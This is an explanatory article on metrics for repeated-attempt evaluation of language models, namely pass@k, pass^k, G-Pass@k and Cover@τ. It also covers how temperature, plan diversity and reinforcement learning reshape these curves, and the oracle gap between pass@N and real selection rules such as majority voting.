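Customer-service agents handle the same kinds of request over and over, so one success in several attempts isn't enough. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such agents, introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. For a single task, it is p^k, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds. With p = 0.9, pass@8 is almost exactly 1, while pass^8 is 0.43. A pass^8 of 0.9 would require p to be about 0.987.

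The unbiased estimate for one task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the share of all groups of k samples that contain only correct ones. The proof is the same as for pass@k, since any group chosen in advance is entirely correct with probability p^k. With nine correct samples out of ten, the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45 = 0.20. The plug-in estimate (c/n)^k would be 0.43. It is too high on average because p^k is convex in p.

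Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula also gives the wrong answer. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured nearly 25%, because GPT-4o solved some tasks almost every time. As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks with p = 1.

### Requiring a minimum share of correct attempts

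Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed G-Pass@k, which covers the range between pass@k and pass^k. It is the probability that at least a share τ of k attempts succeed. If m is τk rounded up, the estimate for one problem is

Σ C(c, j) · C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), summed over j from m to k.

Each term is the share of groups with exactly j correct samples. With m = 1 the sum equals the estimate of pass@k, and with τ = 1 it equals the estimate of pass^k. The formula is exactly unbiased for any n of at least k, by the same argument about groups chosen in advance, although Liu and colleagues present it as an approximation that improves as n grows. They also define mG-Pass@k, the average of G-Pass@k over the thresholds above one half. For k = 16, this is the average of the probabilities of at least 9, at least 10, and so on up to 16 correct attempts.

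Dragoi and colleagues introduced Cover@τ, the share of problems on which p is at least τ. It doesn't involve k. On four-option questions, any τ above 0.25 excludes blind guessing. G-Pass@k approaches Cover@τ as k grows, unless some problems have p exactly equal to τ.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) · Cover@τ dτ, over τ from 0 to 1.

This holds because, for each problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k is the integral of k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) from 0 to p. At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight, so the area under the Cover@τ curve is pass@1. At k = 100, thresholds below 0.03 have 95% of the weight. The same steps give pass^k with the weight kτ^(k − 1). At k = 8, thresholds above 0.7 then have 94% of the weight.

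Cover@τ is harder to estimate than the other scores because it depends on whether p itself is above a threshold, and evaluators can only estimate p from c/n. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) point out in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* that with 16 samples, a threshold of 0.05 requires one correct answer, as pass@16 does, and a threshold of 0.10 requires two. A problem with p = 0.01 has a 15% chance of passing the 0.05 threshold by luck. No estimator can be unbiased for every p, because an estimator's expected value is a polynomial in p, and a polynomial can't jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold.

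Noise matters even more when someone picks the best model for each problem. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained five copies of a model, differing only in random seed, and ran each copy 16 times on 240 geometry problems. Choosing the copy with the highest observed success rate on each problem raised Cover@0.10 by 11.3 percentage points over the best single copy. When they shuffled the outcomes among the copies, which erases any real differences, the gain was still 9.6 points on average. Most of the apparent specialization was therefore luck, although their tests couldn't rule out a small real advantage.

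### How two models swap places

Suppose two models have these success rates on four problems:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Their scores are:

| Score | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| pass@8 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| G-Pass@8, at least half correct | 0.75 | 0.60 |
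| G-Pass@8, at least three-quarters correct | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| pass^8 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Cover@0.3 | 100% | 75% |
| Cover@0.9 | 25% | 50% |

Model A can solve every problem but solves none of them reliably, so it ranks first except on scores that require nearly all the attempts to succeed. The ranking can change only because the two Cover@τ curves cross. If one model's curve were at least as high at every threshold, that model would do at least as well on every score in the table.

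This happens with real models too. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, had agents complete 45 audit spreadsheets for invented companies, eight times each. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tied on a single attempt, at 44%. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, ran agents five times on each of 100 difficult programming tasks written by engineers. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed in full:

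| Benchmark | Model | At least once | Every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FinancialAuditBench | GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 13% |
| FinancialAuditBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 18% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Claude Opus 5.5 | 47% | 9% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | GPT-6 Astra | 36% | 15% |

GPT-6 Astra is less consistent than the other model on audits but more consistent on code, so consistency seems to depend on the task as well as the model. But some of these differences are tiny, such as the gap between 13% and 18%, which amounts to two spreadsheets.

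### How consistent current models are

The best model on FinancialAuditBench, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69% of single attempts. It completed 87% of the spreadsheets correctly at least once in eight attempts, but only 44% all eight times. Other benchmarks from 2026 show similar gaps over three attempts. In *E-Bench* (2026), where agents change the state of software products through a series of tool calls, Kimi-K3 had a pass@3 of 88% and a pass^3 of 59%. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a test of code for engineering simulations, Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77%. That benchmark has only 17 tasks, but it shows that a model with a pass@3 near 100% can still fail many attempts.

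*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of the strongest models. It has 467 tasks in which each step depends on earlier calls to a software service. Pass@5 barely separated the models, ranging from 85.4% to 92.3%, while pass^5 ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. Pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below the single-attempt rate for the leading models, but 26.3 points below it for GPT-5.4-mini.

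Models can be inconsistent even on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. When one success per family was enough, all five scored 100%.

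Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. These figures probably overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times per task on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of (2c/n − 1)², where c is the number of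 successes in n runs. It is 1 for a task that a model always solves or always fails, and 0.04 for one it solves three times out of five. This measure can't replace pass^k, because a weak model can score well by failing every time.

### Test cases are not attempts

All these scores depend on counting attempts correctly. Jiang and colleagues criticise the mistake of counting unit tests as attempts. "Pass@5" then becomes the chance that five tests picked at random include at least one that the program passes, so nearly any program that does something right will score close to 1.

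In their simulation of three agents with eight runs per task, the misused formula gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while counting whole runs gave 0 to 0.125. The faulty code was in their own evaluation framework. They call the corrected score reliability@k, a confusing name because the score is ordinary pass@k, which needs only one success.

They also tried Claude Code, a coding agent, once on each of five real GitHub issues. Its changes passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but it resolved only one issue, and two of its changes broke features that had worked before. Five issues are too few to estimate the usual gap between the share of tests passed and the share of issues resolved. The share of tests passed can still be useful as partial credit, as long as it isn't reported as a success rate.

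### Which score to use

Pass@k suits tasks with a reliable checker and cheap failures, and pass@1 suits users who take the first answer.

*APIFlow-Bench* recommends pass^5 for agents that act on live systems, because they can't retry without consequences. That rules out pass@5, but it doesn't by itself favor pass^5 over pass@1, because an agent with one try at each task succeeds at its pass@1 rate regardless of its pass^5. Pass^k matters when an agent repeats the same task and every failure has serious consequences, or when someone has to decide which tasks an agent can do unattended.

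Two agents that each fail 10% of the time can have very different pass^8 scores. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks has a pass^8 of 0.90, and its operator can find those tasks in a trial and give them to a person. If the second agent instead has a 10% chance of failing each attempt at any task, its pass^8 is 0.43, and the operator can't use a trial to predict where it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent like the second may still be a useful assistant, since a person reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if it acts alone.

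G-Pass@k and Cover@τ are most useful for finding which problems a model can solve by more than luck. The threshold should be well above the success rate of blind guessing, and sixteen samples are often too few. On a four-option question, a blind guesser gets at least 5 of 16 samples right 37% of the time, and at least 8 right about 3% of the time.

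## How temperature, varied prompts and training change the curve

Each curve so far is for one model with one prompt and one temperature. Changing any of these can raise the success rate p on some problems and lower it on others, so a change that improves pass@1 can make pass@100 worse.

### Temperature

At temperature T, the software raises each token's original probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2, these become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2.

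A low temperature therefore strengthens whatever the model already prefers, which helps only if the preference is right. Take two problems that each depend on a single choice between two tokens. At T = 1, the right token has a probability of 0.8 on the easy problem and 0.1 on the hard one:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p, easy problem | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| p, hard problem | 0.012 | 0.10 |
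| pass@1 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| pass@20 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

With one attempt, the lower temperature is slightly better. With 20, the model solves the easy problem at either temperature, so the results differ only on the hard one.

Very high temperatures reduce success rates at every k, because an answer has hundreds or thousands of tokens and one bad token can ruin it. If each token has a 0.01% chance of being a fatal error, a 1,000-token answer has a 90% chance of containing none. If a higher temperature raises the chance per token to 0.1%, that falls to 37%. The best temperature balances these added errors against the gain on hard problems, and it usually rises with k because hard problems matter more at larger k.

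In the best-known example, from the 2021 Codex paper, the best temperature for a 679-million-parameter version of Codex was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Other models have different best temperatures. If evaluators choose the best temperature separately for each k, no single temperature would produce the whole published curve.

### Varying the plan

Temperature adds variety one token at a time, and much of that variety is superficial. Wang and colleagues, who developed PlanSearch, a search method for programming problems, found that even at high temperatures, repeated samples often differed in minor details but shared the same flawed idea.

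In a test of how much a program's success depends on the idea behind it, GPT-4o-mini wrote five solution sketches for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. The success rate for each sketch tended towards either 0% or 100%, so writing more programs from a bad sketch rarely helps.

A calculation shows what this means for repeated attempts. Suppose a problem has ten plausible plans, only one of them works, and a program based on it passes 90% of the time. The chance of success in ten attempts is:

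- 10% if the model picks one plan at random and uses it every time
- 61% if it picks a plan at random for each attempt
- 90% if it tries each plan once.

With k plans and k attempts, trying each plan once is never worse than picking a plan at random for each attempt. If plan i succeeds with probability p_i, trying each plan once fails with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k). Picking at random fails with probability (1 − m)^k, where m is the average of the p_i. The first probability is at most the second, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means.

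PlanSearch looks for different plans systematically:

1. Ask the model for observations about the problem, usually three to six.
2. Form every subset of at most two observations, including the empty one. Five observations give 16 subsets.
3. Show the model the problem with each subset and ask for further observations.
4. Ask for plans in plain language based on combinations of these observations, and have the model write each plan a second time for extra variety.
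5. Have the model turn each plan into a program.

On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, the best single-attempt score was 41.4%. Ordinary repeated sampling reached 60.6% with 200 attempts, and PlanSearch with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 77.0%. Across search methods, the gain from extra attempts closely followed how diverse the ideas were, as scored by another language model.

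Generating 200 programs with PlanSearch takes more compute than drawing 200 ordinary samples, because the model has to write the observations and plans first. The programs also share observations, so they aren't independent attempts. These results are from 2024, and current reasoning models consider plans at length before answering, so the gain from an outside planning procedure is probably smaller now.

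### What reinforcement learning does to the curve

Wang and colleagues suspected that answers lacked variety partly because developers often train chatbots to give one correct answer. The base version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which was not trained to follow instructions, had a much lower pass@1 than the instruction-trained version, but its pass@k overtook the other's as k grew. They saw the same reversal in many, but not all, of the models and benchmarks they tested.

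Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each training problem and a program checks them. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this teaches models to solve new problems. They compared models before and after such training, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem:

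| Tasks | Starting models | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The trained models were better at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32B starting model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. The pattern was similar in all three areas.

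The gap grew with more training. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, pass@1 nearly tripled, but the model could no longer solve about 43 problems that it had previously been able to solve within 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7B starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

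When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was about as varied as the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight also helped a little, but the starting model still overtook the trained one.

The curves don't always cross, even in the paper's own data. All six models trained from Qwen2.5-7B, each with a different algorithm, had a slightly higher pass@256 on MATH500 than the starting model (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Three of the six also did on the Omni-MATH test problems. These differences are too small to show that the models learned to solve new problems, but they contradict the claim that the starting model always has the higher pass@k at large k.

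### Two problems are enough for a crossing

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first success rate to 0.95 and lowers the second to zero:

| Attempts k | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.500 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

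The trained model wins with up to three attempts and loses from four onwards. After training, more attempts can't take it past 50%.

To see why k matters so much, differentiate pass@k for one problem with respect to p:

d/dp [1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

When p rises slightly, pass@k rises by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. At k = 1 this factor is 1 for every problem, so gaining 0.45 on the easier problem outweighs losing 0.02 on the harder one. At k = 100 the factor is 13.5 when p = 0.02 and almost zero when p = 0.5.

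Training never rewards a model for failing the hard problem, so it may seem odd that its success rate would fall. Part of the explanation lies in GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these experiments. GRPO draws a group of answers to each problem, then weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, all the weights are zero if every answer is wrong, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A group of G answers includes both right and wrong ones with probability

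1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

With eight answers, this probability is 99% for the problem with p = 0.5 but only 15% for the one with p = 0.02. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the easier problem. All problems share the same model parameters, so reinforcing what works on the easier one can make the rare solution to the harder one even rarer.

### Whether large-k pass@k marks a limit

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning stays within the limits of the starting models' reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model already contains.

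They supported this conclusion by checking whether the starting model could plausibly have written the trained model's answers. It gave those answers high probabilities, similar to those of its own most typical answers. But the test used only two problems, so it can't show that the starting model could already produce every solution.

Yue and colleagues restrict their claim about a model's limit to practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024, because unlimited sampling would eventually solve every problem. A fall in pass@1,024 after training shows that some solutions have become harder to find, but the model may still have learned something new.

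### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One objection is that base models reach many of their correct answers by bad reasoning, and ordinary pass@k counts these as successes. To fix this, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@k in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It uses the usual unbiased estimator but counts a sample as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the written reasoning before the answer) are correct.

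Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up with or overtook the trained one on ordinary pass@k as k grew. For CoT-Pass@k, an 8B language model judged each piece of reasoning several times, and the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended.

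The advantage was much less clear on other benchmarks. On MATH500 and AMC 2023, the base model soon found well-reasoned solutions too, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too different from the training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with integer answers.

They also prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more probable on average, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. This result concerns only the average answer to each training problem. The proof assumes large groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't cover hard problems on which every answer in a group fails.

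Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning themselves on the hardest problems that the models solved, those with success rates below 5%. The table shows how many of these had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning:

| Problems | Starting model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 (easily guessed problems removed) | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
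| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

These samples are small, and the AIME check used a 7B model, whereas Wen and colleagues tested 32B models. Their judge had to decide whether the reasoning was complete as well as accurate, so it may have rejected sound but brief solutions from the base model. The programming results are the strongest reply to the objection, because the curves still crossed even though a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Bad reasoning therefore probably explains part of the crossing on contest mathematics, but it can't be the whole explanation.

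### Problems gained and lost

Pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, as long as it loses more problems than it gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set and tracked the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had solved before.

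Some of this movement is chance. A problem with p = 0.002 goes unsolved in 256 attempts 60% of the time, so it can appear newly solved without any change in the model. The second experiment is more informative because it changed the training itself. When the model learned only from problems on which all eight of its answers were wrong, its pass@256 on harder benchmarks rose above the base model's. When it learned only from problems it already solved more often, pass@256 tended to fall. (GRPO would learn nothing from groups where every answer is wrong, but this training lowered the probability of each wrong answer, which shifts probability towards other answers.)

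Chen and colleagues call the cause overtraining. If p is 1/8, pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 1, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but can still reduce variety. They go too far in applying this to every problem with at least one success in eight answers, because a problem with p = 0.002 occasionally produces one and its pass@256 is only 40%. But their training records support the broader point. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

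### Longer training and other settings

In *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that the early negative results came from training that was too short or too narrow. Cai and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that long, carefully controlled training can expand what a model can solve, while Wen and colleagues say it found new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

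In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 fell steadily during training, so more training steps alone are not enough to raise it. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a different pattern for a model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1,024 rose early in training and then levelled off without a later decline, while pass@1 kept rising. Training therefore made more problems solvable only at first. The model's size makes this important evidence, because most of the dispute concerns models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

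The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model that had not finished its initial training on text, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When the same model first learned from worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made it more consistent. But k = 32 is too small to reveal the crossings that Yue and colleagues found at larger k.

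For agents, the curves can also cross the other way, with the trained agent behind at small k and ahead at large k. In one category of tool-using tasks in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent scored 33.5% at k = 1, against 36.3% for the base agent. It overtook the base agent at around k = 4 and led by four points at k = 64. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always lower the curve at large k, though the same may not happen in mathematics, because an agent can obtain new information between steps.

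### Adding a teacher

Cai and colleagues reported a larger improvement by combining reinforcement learning with a little help from a stronger model. They repeated three steps for three rounds:

1. Draw 256 answers to each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs to solve them.
2. Choose 20 to 43 problems that it solves very rarely or not at all, and train it on a teacher model's solutions to them.
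3. Choose a range of difficulty that still includes enough solvable problems, and apply GRPO.

Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a starting model failed a problem in all 256 attempts, and the curriculum-trained model solved 226 of these.

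This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, who also found that distillation (training on a stronger model's solutions) raises the curve at every k. The comparison includes no model trained on the teacher's solutions alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the teacher and how much from reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning also did better than the curriculum for Qwen3-8B on two of the three benchmarks.

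One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt and only 16.7% in 256. That is very low for a model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge AIME solutions, and it suggests that something in the evaluation, perhaps a limit on answer length, lowered the score. If so, some of the problems counted as newly solved may only reflect better adaptation to the test. Some pass@1 scores also differ between the paper's tables, such as 46.1% and 63.9% for the same trained model on MATH500.

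### Training for pass@k directly

If ordinary training neglects pass@k because it optimises pass@1, an obvious remedy is to optimise pass@k instead. Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces answer y, and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. The gradient of pass@k is the derivative from before times the gradient of p:

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) · ∇p.

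Since p is the sum of π(y) over all correct answers, and ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y), this becomes

∇pass@k = k·p·(1 − p)^(k − 1) · (average of ∇log π(y) over correct answers).

The weight k(1 − p)^(k − 1) is larger for harder problems. At k = 8 it is 6.9 for p = 0.02 and 0.06 for p = 0.5. But the model can only learn from correct answers that it finds, and each attempt is correct with probability p, so the weight is multiplied by p. The product k·p·(1 − p)^(k − 1) is the probability that exactly one of k attempts is correct, and it is largest at p = 1/k. For k = 8 it is 0.39 at p = 0.125, but 0.14 at p = 0.02 and 0.03 at p = 0.5. If p is zero, the product is also zero, and training for pass@k gives the model no correct answers to learn from.

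Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, found an unbiased estimate of this gradient from n answers, c of them correct, for any k up to n. It gives each answer a reward and otherwise works like ordinary training:

- A correct answer gets k/n.
- A wrong answer gets k/n times the unbiased estimate of pass@(k − 1) from the other n − 1 answers.

With n = 8, k = 4 and one correct answer, the correct answer gets a credit of 0.5 and each wrong one gets 0.21. If five or more are correct, every answer gets 0.5, because every group of four contains a correct one. Training then stops favoring the correct answers to that problem and concentrates on other problems. The version used for most experiments instead gives each answer credit only for what it adds to its groups, which makes the estimate less noisy.

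They trained two models on mathematics with different values of k and tested them on MATH:

| Model | Trained for | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-9B | pass@1 | 22.2% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | pass@8 | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | pass@1 | 51.2% | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | pass@8 | 48.6% | 59.0% | 61.9% |

Training for pass@8 raised the score by about five points at k = 16 and lowered it by about two at k = 1. For both models, the version trained for a given k scored best at that k, for k = 1, 2, 4 and 8. Walder and Karkhanis also report that changing k during training can improve scores at both small and large k.

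The trade-off has a theoretical basis. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Barakat and colleagues (2026) showed that optimising pass@1 and optimising pass@k can push a model in opposing directions.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* compared many such weightings on 25,000 programming problems, using models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Most of them made the pass@k curve flatter during training, so additional attempts brought less improvement. Weights based on pass@k kept the curve steep and gave the highest pass@100 of the fixed weightings. But training with them can stall, because they emphasize problems the model can't solve and give too little weight to those of medium difficulty. Among weights proportional to p(1 − p)^α, those that focused on problems with success rates between 0.3 and 0.5 gave the best results at both pass@1 and pass@100. Exact training for pass@100 would concentrate on much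 harder problems, around p = 0.01.

The method the paper is named after focuses more on hard problems at first, then less as the success rate rises. It also penalizes wrong answers more when the model's output becomes less varied. It reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting for the 7B model, and 2,000 steps earlier for the 32B model. On LiveCodeBench, it also scored higher than the alternatives at every k.

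Chen and colleagues use the weight k(1 − p)^(k − 1) to choose which problems to train on. Since p is unknown, they average the weight over the values of p that are plausible given the number of correct answers out of eight. For k = 256, 97% of the total weight falls on problems with no correct answers. Their main experiments used the milder k = 16. The table compares pass@256 for the base model, a standard training algorithm called REINFORCE, and their method:

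| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Weighted by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The weighted method also raised pass@1 on every benchmark, for example from 28.5% to 37.1% on OlympiadBench. It clearly prevents most of the loss at large k. The evidence that it outperforms the base model there is much weaker, because the only large gain, on AIME 2025, is three problems out of 30.

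Another approach avoids choosing a single k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the model to maximise log p, which combines pass@k at every k:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Each term is a failure rate at some k divided by k, so raising log p lowers all the failure rates, with more emphasis on small k. The derivative is 1/p, which gives hard problems more weight but still gives easier ones some. In the paper's experiments, this method did better than Pass@K Policy Optimization at every k tested. Pass@K Policy Optimization was trained for pass@16 in that comparison, so using a different k, or changing k during training, might have narrowed the gap.

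## The oracle ceiling and majority voting

Pass@N is an upper limit on the success rate of any system that returns one of its N samples, because if all N are wrong, whatever the system picks is wrong. The limit holds whether a majority vote, a reward model or a human judge makes the choice. It doesn't apply to a system that writes something new after seeing the samples, for example by repairing a program that failed a test, because the new answer may be right even when all N samples were wrong.

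A system can reach the limit if it has a proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof. Brown and colleagues had models write Lean proofs for MiniF2F-MATH. A system could have run the checker on every sample and returned the first proof it accepted, so its success rate would have equaled coverage. Even then, the checker only confirms that a proof is valid for the formal statement, so the proof is useless if somebody translated the problem into Lean wrongly.

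### Measuring the oracle gap

Measuring the oracle gap, the distance between pass@N and a real selection rule, requires problems with known answers:

1. Draw N samples of each problem and save them.
2. Grade every sample.
3. Apply the selection rule without giving it the grades.
4. Count the problems where the rule returned a correct sample, those where it missed a correct sample, and those with no correct sample at all.

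The oracle gap is the share of problems where at least one sample was correct but the selection rule chose a wrong one. A better rule can help only with those problems. If no sample was correct, the system needs more samples or a better model.

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, ran several selection rules on one fixed pool. The pool held five programs by Qwen3.6-35B for each LiveCodeBench problem, drawn in three separate runs, which gave 2,888 sets of five. A problem counts as gained if the first sample was wrong and the rule picked a correct one, and as lost if the first sample was right and the rule picked a wrong one:

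| Selection rule | Success rate | Correct sample missed | Gained | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First sample | 72.3% | 11.7% | | |
| Smaller language model from another family | 74.3% | 9.8% | 175 | 118 |
| Tests that a model wrote | 75.0% | 9.0% | 80 | 2 |
| Language model from the same family | 75.8% | 8.2% | 199 | 98 |
| Public tests from the problem | 80.5% | 3.6% | 235 | 0 |
| Oracle | 84.1% | 0 | 339 | 0 |

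In the remaining 15.9% of cases, none of the five programs was correct, so no rule could succeed.

The same-family language model and the model-written tests have success rates less than a percentage point apart, which is within the margin of error. But the language model discards 98 answers that were already right, compared with two for the tests. The result for public tests may be too high, because Hu checked only 50 problems for overlap between the public tests and the ones used for grading.

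A selector's losses matter most when there is little to gain. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, all five samples gave the same answer 88% of the time. Pass@5 was 50.7%, three points above the first sample's 47.6%, so even an oracle could have gained only 18 of 594 cases. Selection by the same-family language model gained five cases and lost 15, a net loss of ten. Majority voting also finished ten cases below the first sample. Measuring pass@5 on a small graded set would have shown a developer that no selection rule could help much there.

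The result of a majority vote also depends on how the system decides whether two answers are the same. If it compares them as text, 1/2 and 0.5 count as different answers and split the vote. On hard MATH problems, Hu compared an ordinary vote with a rule that groups mathematically equivalent answers and picks from the largest group. Out of 750 cases, the grouping rule got 39 right that the ordinary vote got wrong, and got four wrong that the ordinary vote got right, a net improvement of 4.7 percentage points.

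To plot voting accuracy against N, evaluators usually draw one large pool of samples and take random subsets of it. Brown and colleagues averaged over 100 subsets of each size. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) used every possible subset when there were at most 5,000, and otherwise used 2,000 random ones.

Ties need a rule that doesn't depend on the answer key. If the system breaks them at random, a vote between two samples is exactly as accurate as a single sample. Both samples are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the system picks the correct one half the time. The vote's accuracy is therefore p² + p(1 − p) = p.

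### The plateau in 2024

Brown and colleagues tested three selection rules on their 10,000 samples per MATH problem: a majority vote, the sample with the highest reward-model score, and a vote weighted by those scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the rule that improved most raised its accuracy only from 40.50% to 41.41%, so its oracle gap grew from 42 to 57 points.

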